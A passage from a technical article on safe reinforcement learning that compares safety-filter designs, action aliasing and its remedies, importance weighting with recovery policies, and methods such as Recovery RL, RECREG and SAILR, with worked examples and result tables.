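The method requires the action dimensions to be independent given the state, as they are in the usual Gaussian policies. If the reward also penalises proposals outside the limits, the program can use the ordinary score for the immediate reward and the clipped score for all later rewards.

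### Filter in the environment or filter in the policy

An engineer can treat the projection as part of the environment and leave the learning algorithm unchanged, or make the projection the last layer of the policy network and differentiate through it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs. The system in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the second, sampling an action, projecting it and evaluating the critic at the projected action.

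The comparison includes deterministic policies, which output one action $f_\theta(s)$ instead of a distribution. They have no score, so the algorithm learns an action-value critic $Q(s,a)$ and uses its slope in $a$ to find which change of action would raise the return. The table gives the gradient for each case, with $a=\Phi_s(a')$ and, for a deterministic policy, $a'=f_\theta(s)$.

| Policy | Filter in the environment | Filter in the policy |
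|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,A_{\text{env}}(s,a')]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s)\,A_{\text{pol}}(s,a)]$ |
| Deterministic | $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s)\,\nabla_{a'}Q_{\text{env}}(s,a')]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(s)\,\nabla_{a'}\Phi_s(a')\,\nabla_a Q_{\text{pol}}(s,a)]$ |

The critic learns the value of *proposing* an action in the environment design and the value of *executing* one in the policy design. All four expressions concern $J_{\text{mix}}$, and none estimates the gradient of $J$.

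Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same optimal value function, because both describe the same sequence of proposal, projection and outcome. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) adds that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the best achievable performance. Its ideal filter intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set of states from which safety can still be maintained.

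Markgraf and colleagues show that, for stochastic policies, the two designs make identical updates from identical starting parameters if the critic predicts only state values and the advantages come from GAE. GAE uses the observed rewards and the critic's predictions at the visited states, none of which depends on whether we call the action $a'$ or $\Phi_s(a')$. Both designs also use the proposal's score. The paper's lemma covers algorithms derived directly from the policy gradient theorem, but the argument should extend to PPO if its ratio uses the proposal's probabilities. Under these conditions, a differentiable projection layer adds computation without changing the updates.

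Deterministic policies need the derivative of the projection in the policy design. For flat constraints, Gros and colleagues show that this derivative is a matrix $M=NN^\top$, where the columns of $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors along the part of the boundary the action has reached. Suppose the filter limits a cart's forward and sideways speeds to between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. If the policy proposes $(0.5,0.1)$, the cart executes $(0.2,0.1)$. If the critic's gradient at the executed action is $(-1,2)$, multiplying by $M$ gives $(0,2)$, because a small change in the proposed forward speed doesn't change the executed action.

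Leaving $M$ out gives $(-1,2)$, which is biased for the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$. One defence of such shortcuts is that the filter seldom acts. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) ignores the shield when computing the gradient and bounds the resulting bias by a multiple of the probability that the shield acts. Its shield replaces actions instead of projecting them, and the proof assumes that the expected cost is convex in the policy. The bound is of little use when a filter acts at nearly every step, as some filters did in the experiments below.

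### Action aliasing and the zero gradient

In the last example, the zero in $(0,2)$ is the correct derivative, but the critic's slope of $-1$ shows that a lower forward speed would earn more. The policy has to cross the limit before it can benefit, and the gradient does not move it in that direction. Markgraf and colleagues call the cause *action aliasing*, meaning that different unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action, and so to the same reward and next state.

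The aliased proposals lie in the *normal cone* of a boundary point, the set of outward directions that project back to it. On a flat edge the cone is a single line, so the signal is lost only along that line. At a corner it is a wedge, and a proposal inside the wedge loses its signal in every direction. For example, $(0.5,0.6)$ and all proposals near it project to the corner $(0.2,0.2)$.

When the filter is part of the environment, an exact critic is flat across aliased proposals because it must give the same value to all proposals that project to the same safe action. If the filter is instead part of the policy, the critic can have a useful slope, but the projection's Jacobian $\nabla_{a'}\Phi_s(a')$ lacks full rank and removes the component of that slope perpendicular to the boundary. Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021) named this the zero-gradient problem in *Escaping from Zero Gradient* and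 warn that it is worst early in training, when a new network's outputs are likely to fall far outside the safe set.

If both critics are exact, then $Q_{\text{env}}(s,a')=Q_{\text{pol}}(s,\Phi_s(a'))$, and the chain rule makes the two deterministic gradients equal. The designs therefore differ only because critics are inexact. In the environment design, an approximate critic may keep some slope across the aliased region. The policy may escape the region by following this slope, but the slope can also point the wrong way. In the policy design, the Jacobian removes that direction from the gradient regardless of the critic's error. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) warn in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that aliasing lets actor-critic methods overvalue unsafe proposals, which is dangerous once the filter is removed.

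Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both failures with a quadrotor drone in one fixed state, where the best action lies inside the safe set. They train a critic and then update a deterministic policy 50 times. With the filter in the environment, the policy settles on an unsafe proposal whose projection is not the best action. With the filter in the policy, the policy moves along the boundary of the safe set but never inwards.

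Stochastic policies also have this problem. If the cart's reward is changed so that slower is better, and the standard deviation stays at 0.1, the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$ with respect to the mean is minus the probability that a proposal falls below the limit. This gradient is $-0.16$ at a mean of 0.3, $-0.0013$ at 0.5, and about $-0.0000003$ at 0.7. The proposed-action estimator is unbiased at all three means, but at 0.5 only about one proposal in 740 falls below the limit, and only those proposals provide evidence that slower is better. A batch of 1,000 steps has a 26% chance of containing none.

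The gradient is small here because the objective is flat, so a better critic would reduce the noise in the estimate but not make the gradient larger. Markgraf and colleagues write that the vanishing-gradient problem does not apply to stochastic policies. That is true of the problem caused by the projection's rank-deficient Jacobian, which never enters the score-function gradient, but that gradient can still become too small to use.

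### Ways to restore a signal

*SAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) softens the projection during training. It first pulls the policy's output part of the way towards the safe set, then samples a proposal around the result and applies the exact projection before execution. The soft step shrinks the component perpendicular to the boundary by a factor of $1+\kappa$ instead of removing it. With $\kappa=9$, an output of 0.5 on the cart becomes 0.23. Proposals sampled around 0.23 fall below the limit 38% of the time, so the gradient with respect to the original output is about $-0.038$, nearly 30 times larger than before.

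The soft map is part of the policy that generates the proposals, so differentiating through it adds no bias to the gradient of that policy's $J_{\text{mix}}$. Li and colleagues remove the soft map after training, so the deployed policy differs slightly from the trained one. On nine simulated tasks in which three carriers transport a shared load, adding the exact filter alone lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%, while adding both the filter and the soft map gave a rate of about 68%.

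Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the projection. At each state, their algorithm finds the feasible action furthest in the direction of the critic's gradient, takes a small step towards it from the current projected action, and trains the network to output the result. Suppose the cart may move at 0 to 0.2 metres per second, slower is better, and the policy outputs 0.7, which is projected to 0.2. The algorithm finds 0, and a step of one tenth gives a target of 0.18. The network learns to move from 0.7 towards 0.18, although the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$ at 0.7 is zero. With finitely many states and an exact critic, they prove that the policy never gets worse and converges to a stationary point. For neural networks, the regression step is a heuristic and does not estimate $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$.

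When the filter is treated as part of the environment, the most common remedy is to subtract a penalty $w\lVert a'-\Phi_s(a')\rVert^2$ from the reward. The penalty grows with distance from the safe set, so proposals that project to the same action no longer receive the same reward. In the cart example, with a policy mean of 0.5 and $w=0.1$, the penalty contributes about $-0.06$ to the gradient, over 40 times the task reward's contribution of $-0.0013$. The penalty is meant to change the objective, and with full returns the estimator is unbiased for the gradient of the new objective, $J_{\text{mix}}$ minus the expected penalties.

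A reward penalty can't fix the Jacobian in the policy design, so researchers add the same squared distance directly to the policy's loss. Markgraf and colleagues call this a *per-sample loss*. It is computed separately for each step, so it doesn't account for how the current action affects later interventions. It is also zero inside the safe set, so it can move a proposed action to the boundary but not into the interior.

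They propose a *penalty critic* instead, a separate network that predicts the discounted sum of future penalties after a given proposal. The policy update uses the task critic's gradient through the projection, minus the penalty critic's gradient at the unprojected proposal. This can push the policy into the interior of the safe set, because actions well inside the set may lead to states with fewer interventions later. Unlike the per-sample loss, the penalty critic also gives the policy design the same objective as a reward penalty in the environment design.

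### Results on four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested these remedies with two algorithms. TD3 trains a deterministic policy with action-value critics, and A2C trains a stochastic policy with a state-value critic. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot past obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The researchers trained each version seven times, tested each run on ten seeds, and tried penalty weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0.

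The table shows mean returns for TD3, where higher is better. The columns with a remedy use the weight with the highest mean.

| Task | Environment, plain | Environment, reward penalty | Policy, plain | Policy, per-sample loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
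| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy design did much worse than the environment design on the three harder tasks, and several of its runs failed to converge. This fits the account of aliasing, in which an imperfect critic can let the environment design escape aliasing. Both remedies for the policy design helped on every task. The penalty critic did better than the per-sample loss on three tasks, and the per-sample loss did better on navigation, where the best safe actions usually lie on the boundary.

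The comparison somewhat favours the versions with a remedy, because each had four chances to get a good test result and each plain version had one. Results also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 on navigation. TD3 reuses old data and relies on approximate critics, so even its plain versions give biased estimates of $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$.

Reward penalties could also lower the return. On the pendulum, raising the penalty weight to 2.0 lowered TD3's return from $-11.5$ to $-45.5$. In the energy task, a weight of 1.0 eliminated interventions but reduced the return from $-16.1$ to $-23.1$.

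The A2C results are a better test of how useful an unbiased gradient is, because A2C scores the proposed action. As the lemma predicts, the two plain designs had identical results. On the pendulum they performed very poorly, with a return of $-177$ and about 170 interventions per test episode. A reward penalty raised the return to $-24.6$, and a per-sample loss on the Gaussian's mean raised it to $-7.1$. Both remedies bias the gradient for $J_{\text{mix}}$ but led to a far higher $J_{\text{mix}}$.

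Elsewhere the gains were smaller or absent. On the quadrotor, the reward penalty raised A2C's return from $-66.1$ to $-50.3$. On navigation, plain A2C was already the best version, at $-19.5$, and every remedy made it worse. (The printed A2C results for the per-sample loss in the energy task repeat the TD3 figures exactly, probably a copying error.)

Differentiating through the projection was slow. TD3 took 3.6 times as long with the filter in the policy as with the filter in the environment on navigation, and over 12 times as long on the energy task.

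Leaving the filter in the environment can fail, although these results suggest it is a safe default. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft actor-critic (SAC) to balance a pole on a cart. SAC has a stochastic policy but follows the slope of an action-value critic. Six of ten runs reached a return of about 136, but the other four learned nothing and stayed at 32 or below. In one of these stalled runs, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single executed action. The critic's value varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run.

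A correction penalty with a weight of 0.3 fixed all four stalled runs and did not affect the others. A weight of 1 only partly fixed one run. Training the critic on executed actions instead still left one run in ten stalled, even with the penalty, and made training about six times slower because the program had to solve a projection for every target action.

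## Importance sampling and off-policy learning from overridden data

The unbiased estimators so far all give the gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$. An engineer who plans to remove the recovery policy after training cares about $J$ instead, but has only data from the mixed policy. The standard remedy is importance sampling, which weights each sample by its probability under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Weighting whole trajectories gives the gradient of $J$, provided the weights exist, but weighting single steps generally gives the gradient of neither $J$ nor $J_{\text{mix}}$.

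### Weights for whole trajectories

Suppose the recovery policy $\mu$ takes over outside a fixed set of states $\mathcal M$, as it does for the legged robot. In the ratio of trajectory probabilities, the dynamics and the main policy's own steps cancel, which leaves the recovery steps:

$$W(\tau)=\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\theta^{\text{mix}}(\tau)}=\prod_{t:\,s_t\notin\mathcal M}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)},\qquad \nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta^{\text{mix}}}\Big[W(\tau)\,R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

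The scores now come from every step, including recovery steps, because the main policy would have been in control there.

In this version of the two-state example, the recovery policy is random. At $s_2$ it plays "slow" with probability 0.9 and earns 2, or "fast" with probability 0.1 and earns 0. The main policy plays each action with probability 1/2.

| Episode | Probability | Return | Weight | Summed score | Product |
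|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "slow" at $s_1$ | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "fast", then "slow" | 0.45 | 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| "fast", then "fast" | 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The average is $-0.25$, which is the correct gradient of $J$. The masked gradient for the same system is $+0.2$, which is the correct gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$. The signs differ because going to $s_2$ yields a high return with the recovery policy on, but without it the main policy would waste half its visits there.

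The method works only if the recovery policy has some chance of taking every action the main policy might take. Suppose the reward for "fast" at $s_2$ were 10 instead of 0. The last row would then contribute $0.05\times5\times10=2.5$, and the gradient of $J$ would be 2.25. If the recovery policy always chose "slow", that row would never occur, and the estimate would stay at $-0.25$ whatever the reward for "fast". More data wouldn't fix this, because it would contain no information about "fast" at $s_2$.

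Even with full coverage, the variance grows quickly with the length of a recovery. In the example, the average squared weight is 2.78 for one recovery step. Weights multiply across steps, so over 159 such steps, the average length of a recovery on the simulated Ant, it would be about $10^{70}$. For two Gaussian policies with the same standard deviation and means $z$ standard deviations apart, the average squared weight is $e^{z^2}$ per step and action dimension. If the standard deviations differ, it is infinite when the main policy's is at least $\sqrt2$ times the recovery policy's. Adding a little noise to a deterministic controller therefore makes the weights well defined, but their variance is still too high for them to be usable.

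### Weights for single steps

A tempting shortcut is to weight each recovery step by its own ratio, $w_t=\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)/\mu(a_t|s_t)$, and leave everything else alone. Daneshmand and colleagues split the resulting estimator into two sums:

$$\hat g_{\text{IS}}=\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal M}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,A_t+\sum_{t:\,s_t\notin\mathcal M}w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,A_t.$$

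The sum over $\mathcal M$ is the masked gradient. The sum over recovery steps is an addition, and we can find its mean by averaging over the recovery policy's actions at one state. The factor $\mu$ cancels:

$$\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\,A_{\text{mix}}(s,a)=\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q_{\text{mix}}(s,a).$$

The main policy never acts at $s$ during training, so the correct contribution to $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$ from $s$ is zero. The added term would be correct if the main policy acted at $s$ for one step and the mixed system then resumed control. It is zero only in special cases, such as when every action at $s$ leads to the same expected return.

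In the example, the addition is $-0.25$, so the single-step estimator averages $0.2-0.25=-0.05$, which equals neither $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}=0.2$ nor $\nabla J=-0.25$. It differs from $\nabla J$ because the states in the data still follow the mixed policy's distribution, and the advantages still include the effect of later interventions by the recovery policy.

This estimator also passes the quick test suggested for shields, since the weights make its scores average to zero and the baseline doesn't affect its mean. However, it still treats the main policy as having made choices it didn't make.

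### Why truncation doesn't rescue deterministic recovery

With continuous actions, a deterministic recovery policy has no density, so the importance ratio is undefined. At a recovery state, a Gaussian main policy has zero probability of choosing exactly the recovery action, so no weights can make actions sampled from one policy match the distribution of the other.

A program may still compute invalid importance weights for overridden actions. Daneshmand and colleagues' recovery policy always takes the mean action of a SAC network, but the network also outputs a standard deviation. A programmer could therefore divide the target policy's density at that action by the network's density there. If the two policies have the same standard deviation and their means are two standard deviations apart, the weight is 0.135 every time the recovery policy acts in such a state. Valid weights would average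 1 over the data.

V-trace and Retrace, two widely used off-policy methods, cap each step's ratio to reduce variance. Daneshmand and colleagues point out that capping doesn't solve the problem here, because the ratio is undefined before the cap applies. One could treat the density of a point mass as infinite and set the ratio to zero. The single-step estimator would then become the masked gradient. The whole-trajectory estimator would discard every episode that includes a recovery, so it would provide no information about what the main policy does outside the safe region.

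With discrete actions, the ratio exists under deterministic recovery, but it equals $\pi_\theta(a|s)$, which is never above 1. Capping it at 1 or more therefore has no effect, and the data still lack the actions that the recovery policy never takes.

With a random recovery policy, truncation reduces the variance but also changes the mean. In the example, a cap of 1 with an exact critic moves the single-step average from $-0.05$ to $0.13$. This happens to be closer to $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$, because the cap shrinks the term that masking removes.

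### Masking against weighting in experiments

Daneshmand and colleagues had to make their recovery policies stochastic to compare the methods, so they sampled the recovery action from the SAC network's action distribution instead of taking the mean. They trained with the masked gradient throughout and computed the single-step weights alongside it.

The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. On HalfCheetah, the measured value never exceeded 0.5% of the number of recovery steps, and the weighted gradient's variance was up to $8\times10^{12}$ times the masked gradient's. On Ant, where the recovery policy is weaker and at first behaves more like the main policy, this ratio stayed near $10^{13}$ for the first 1.2 million steps.

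On the Go1, by contrast, the variance ratio was mostly 1 and never went above about 40, even though the effective sample size stayed below 3% and fell as low as 0.007%. This can happen because effective sample size depends only on the weights' relative sizes. If one weight is $10^{-20}$ and the rest are much smaller, the effective sample size is about one step, but the sum of the weights is negligible, so the weighted gradient effectively equals the masked one.

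The variance ratios don't compare the two estimators fairly, because the masked gradient estimates $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$ and the weighted one has a different mean. An estimator that always returned zero would have lower variance than either. The ratios do show that the added term is too noisy to be useful when the two policies act differently, as they are meant to.

Daneshmand and colleagues also trained policies with the weighted gradient, capping the weights at 10. On the Ant, the final reward was 793 with truncated weights and 1,325 with masking. On the Go1, it was 4,884 with truncated weights and 5,243 with masking. On HalfCheetah, the difference was within seed noise. The Ant fell less often with truncated weights (2,066 times, compared with 4,682 with masking), which the researchers attribute to a weaker policy rather than safer behaviour.

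This is decent evidence for masking over truncated single-step weights when the goal is $J_{\text{mix}}$. It doesn't separate the harm done by bias from the harm done by noise, and it doesn't test whole-trajectory weights, the version meant for $J$. Randomness in the recovery policy may also cause falls. There were 4,682 falls with masking on the Ant, compared with 866 in the paper's main experiment, where the recovery policy took its mean action. The two batches may differ in other ways, but noise in the recovery controller is unlikely to help.

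### Keeping the weights bounded

Language-model training has a similar problem when a model learns from solutions that something else wrote. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RL-PLUS*, note that the correct ratio has very high variance when the two sources differ, and that using the model's own old probability in the denominator is biased. They put both in the denominator:

$$w=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_\omega(a|s)+\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a|s)},$$

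where $\pi_\omega$ is the outside source. This weight can never exceed twice PPO's usual ratio. Since $\pi_\omega$ is usually unknown, they estimate it as an even blend of the old policy and a uniform distribution.

The bound comes with a bias that Dong and colleagues acknowledge and describe as controlled. With the recovery policy at $s_2$ as the outside source, the weights are 0.71 for "slow" and 1.67 for "fast", and they average 0.81 over the recovery policy's actions instead of 1. The formula is exact only when half the actions come from the main policy and half from the outside source, in which case the weights at $s_2$ would average 1.

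A robot could collect a real mixture by switching recovery off in a random share $\varepsilon$ of episodes. The whole-trajectory weight is then

$$\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\varepsilon\,p_\theta(\tau)+(1-\varepsilon)\,p_\theta^{\text{mix}}(\tau)}\le\frac1\varepsilon,$$

and the estimator is unbiased for $\nabla J$ even if recovery is deterministic. With continuous actions and deterministic recovery, an episode that never leaves the safe region has weight 1. An episode with a recovery in it has weight 0, and an unprotected episode that leaves the region has weight $1/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.05$ that last weight is 20. The price is that one episode in twenty runs without protection, and all the information about behaviour outside the safe region comes from those episodes. For a robot that a fall could destroy, this rules the method out.

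### Which transition to store

Q-learning doesn't need the importance ratio because its update uses the reward and next state that followed action $a$ in state $s$, and given $s$ and $a$, these don't depend on which controller chose $a$ or how likely it was to do so. A deterministic recovery policy therefore doesn't lead to division by an undefined density. The implementation must still specify whether to store the proposed action or the executed one.

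In the example of the car whose shield replaces acceleration with braking, the reward is 1 for braking and 0 for coasting. Suppose that a few risky attempts to accelerate brought high rewards before the shield learned to block them, leaving acceleration with a learned value of 2. The table shows the final values once the shield blocks every attempt.

| Action stored at a blocked step | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
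|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Executed | 1 | 0 | 2 (never updated) |
| Both, with a target of zero for the rejected one | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Storing proposed actions makes the shield part of the environment, which suits $J_{\text{mix}}$. Braking and accelerating have equal value while the shield is on, but if someone removes it, the policy may accelerate when it should brake.

Storing executed actions is suitable for optimizing $J$, but only if every action continues to be executed. Here acceleration is no longer executed, so its estimated value stays at 2 and a greedy agent proposes it forever. With a neural network, updates for other actions would also change this estimate, with no data on acceleration to constrain the direction of the change.

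A program can also store the same outcome twice, once under the proposed action and once under the executed action. The second label is consistent with $J_{\text{mix}}$ if the shield would have accepted the executed action as a proposal, since proposing it would then have had the same effect. In that case, the program gains a transition without another environment step. If the shield would have rejected the executed action too, which can happen when every option looks risky, the second label is wrong for $J_{\text{mix}}$.

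In the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2023) compared four options for what an agent learns from when its action is overridden: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, and both. In their benchmarks on an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor, adding a penalty whenever the safety mechanism intervened improved training, although it also changes the objective.

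### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known algorithm that stores proposed actions. It trains a *safety critic* $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$ to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The critic and a recovery policy first learn from offline examples of violations, such as a robot arm knocking over blocks. During training, the main policy proposes an action, and the recovery policy takes over for that step if $Q_{\text{risk}}$ exceeds a threshold.

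The trigger therefore reads the proposed action, so Recovery RL is action-triggered. This matters for anyone who moves the method to a policy gradient, because masking the blocked steps would be biased for $\nabla J_{\text{mix}}$ and scoring the proposals would not. (Daneshmand and colleagues gave their PPO version a state trigger, which makes it a different system.)

The algorithm records each step twice, with the proposed action for training the main policy and with the executed action for training the safety critic and recovery policy. This lets the main policy learn from the outcomes of its proposals, while the safety critic learns the effects of the executed actions.

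Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the relabelling on a task in which a robot arm must pull out one block without toppling the others. When they trained the main policy on executed actions instead, it rarely succeeded. The main policy was a SAC agent, which depends on its critic, so the likely cause is that the critic never learned what followed from the blocked proposals (see the table).

On six simulated tasks, the method's ratio of task successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot steering around obstacles, the ratio was 3 times as high, with three runs per algorithm. These results are for the combined system, with the recovery policy available throughout.

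Stored proposals can become outdated because the safety critic and recovery policy keep learning. An old record may contain a proposal that was executed but that the trigger would now block, or a recovery that the recovery policy would now handle differently. SAC replays such records many times. Executed transitions don't become outdated, because the physics stays the same. The harm seems limited, at least on the block task, where freezing the safety critic and recovery policy after pretraining made performance somewhat worse.

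### RECREG and the safety-aware update

Goodall and Belardinelli designed RECREG partly to correct Recovery RL. They object that relabelling lets the agent keep proposing unsafe actions, which is true when the recovery policy earns as much reward as the alternatives, as in the car example. But relabelling does correct an inflated value, from 2 to 1 in the table. The agent gets stuck with the inflated value when it stores only the executed actions.

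Their remedy, the zero target in the last row of the table, changes the Q-learning update to

$$(\mathbf B_{\text{safe}}Q)(s,a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if the shield permits } a \text{ in } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Applying this update to any two value tables multiplies the distance between them by at most $\gamma$, because differences between permitted entries shrink as in ordinary Q-learning and rejected entries are zero in both tables. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single table, which gives the best return available from permitted actions when rewards are non-negative.

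That return is generally neither $J$ nor $J_{\text{mix}}$. But $J$ and $J_{\text{mix}}$ coincide for the policy that follows the table greedily, wherever a permitted action is available, because that policy never triggers the shield. The method also learns the values of rejected actions without running them, which removes part of the exploration problem in Langlois and Everitt's theorem.

RECREG also estimates an action's risk on the assumption that the backup policy takes over permanently afterwards, whereas Recovery RL assumes that the mixed policy continues. If an action carries a 1% risk when the backup takes over and a 5% risk when the mixed policy continues, then with a 2% threshold RECREG allows it and Recovery RL doesn't. The set of actions RECREG permits therefore depends less on how risky the main policy currently is.

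To keep the total chance of a violation below $\varepsilon$, RECREG gives each step an allowance $\varepsilon_t$, with the allowances summing to at most $\varepsilon$. An even split is simple but very restrictive, since a 1% budget over 100 steps leaves 0.01% per step. In practice, the program tracks the remaining budget and subtracts only the immediate risk of each step. The permitted actions then depend on the remaining budget, so the state should include that budget; otherwise, the update has no fixed target to converge to.

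The closest comparison is with ProbShield, an earlier method that divides the remaining risk among possible next states. Both methods were given the exact transition probabilities in these tests.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG return | RECREG safety | ProbShield return | ProbShield safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
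| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

RECREG had the higher return on all four tasks. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety level on one task, by about the size of the reported error. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to its larger action space, which is harder to optimise.

The convergence theorem assumes that rewards are nonnegative, but the streaming task has negative returns, so some of its rewards must be negative. In the car example, if coasting gave a reward of $-1$ and braking gave $-2$, the rejected acceleration would have the highest value, zero, so the agent would keep proposing it and receiving the $-2$ from braking. Adding a constant to every reward would restore the assumption, but on tasks where episodes can end early, this also changes which policy is best.

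For tasks with image inputs, RECREG's published deep-learning algorithm doesn't use the safety-aware update for the main policy. It stores executed actions, trains a model to predict their outcomes, and then improves the main policy on imagined episodes that the main policy controls alone. In effect, this optimises the model's estimate of $J$, so it uses no importance weights and doesn't need a random recovery policy. The estimate's accuracy is limited by the model's predictions for unsafe actions, which the shield keeps out of the training data. On the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, RECREG had the highest returns of the methods tested and a low violation rate, over five seeds. One of the rules was to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

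## Penalties and early termination: changing the objective on purpose

Masking, rescoring and reweighting are all ways to estimate the gradient of a fixed objective, $J_{\text{mix}}$ or $J$. A designer can instead define a new decision problem in which an intervention is an ordinary event with its own reward, and run an unmodified algorithm on it. The gradient estimate is then unbiased for the new problem's return, almost by construction. It is harder to tell whether a policy that does well in the new problem also does well in the original one.

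### SAILR: ending the episode at the override

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, answer that question with a proof. They designed their algorithm, SAILR, for main policies that will eventually run alone. It starts from an estimate $\bar Q(s,a)$ of the discounted probability of failure if the system takes action $a$ now and the recovery policy $\mu$ acts from then on. SAILR overrides a proposed action when

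$$\bar A(s,a)=\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta,$$

where $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the risk if the recovery policy takes over immediately and $\eta$ is a threshold.

Suppose the recovery policy would fail 1% of the time from the current state, and the proposed action raises this to 4%. The increase of 0.03 exceeds $\eta=0.02$, so the recovery policy takes over. In a worse state, the recovery policy might fail 60% of the time and the proposed action 55%, so SAILR allows the action. A rule that compares the risk itself with a threshold, like the one in Recovery RL, would switch to the recovery policy even though it is more likely to fail.

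The recovery policy then steers the system to safety, but the program leaves those steps out of the training data. It records the proposed action that triggered the override, gives it a reward $\tilde R$ such as $-1$, and marks the episode as finished. Up to that point the original problem and the new one have the same dynamics, so the shortened episodes are valid samples from the new problem. The main policy sampled every action in them, including the last. PPO can therefore treat them as on-policy data, and the score-function estimator is unbiased for the gradient of $\tilde J$, the main policy's expected return in the new problem.

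In the two-state example, suppose reaching $s_2$ ends the episode with a penalty of 1. Then $\tilde J=(1-p)-p=1-2p$, and its gradient at $p=1/2$ is $-0.5$. The gradient of $J_{\text{mix}}$ was $+0.25$, and that of $J$ was $-0.25$ or $+2.25$, depending on whether "fast" at $s_2$ would earn 0 or 10 without the recovery policy. The gradient of $\tilde J$ is the same in both cases, because the episode ends before the agent can take "fast" at $s_2$.

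The method also wastes data. The robot must still carry out each recovery, but the policy update uses no data from after the first override in an episode. The program may still use those steps to improve $\bar Q$.

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) ends the episode at an actual violation instead. This also lets ordinary algorithms handle a constrained problem, but the learner has to commit violations to learn from them.

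### What the guarantees require

Wagener and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that a failure ends all further reward. Let $P(\pi)$ be the discounted probability that policy $\pi$, acting alone, would at some point propose an action that the rule overrides. They prove that

$$|\tilde R|\,P(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi)\;\le\;\Big(|\tilde R|+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P(\pi).$$

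So $\tilde J$ is a pessimistic version of $J$. For a policy that never triggers an override, $J$, $\tilde J$ and $J_{\text{mix}}$ are all equal, even though their gradients may have pointed in different directions during training. With any negative $\tilde R$, no optimal policy of the new problem triggers an override.

Now let $\hat\pi$ be a learned policy whose return in the new problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and let $\pi^*$ be any policy we want to compare it with. Writing $F$ for the discounted probability of failure when the main policy acts alone, and $F_{\text{mix}}$ for the same probability with overrides on, the guarantees are

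$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\Big(|\tilde R|+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon,\qquad F(\hat\pi)\le F_{\text{mix}}(\hat\pi)+\frac{\varepsilon}{|\tilde R|}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a penalty of 1, the first bound is useful. If the comparison policy would trigger an override 1% of the time, the learned policy loses at most about $1+\varepsilon$ out of a maximum return of 100.

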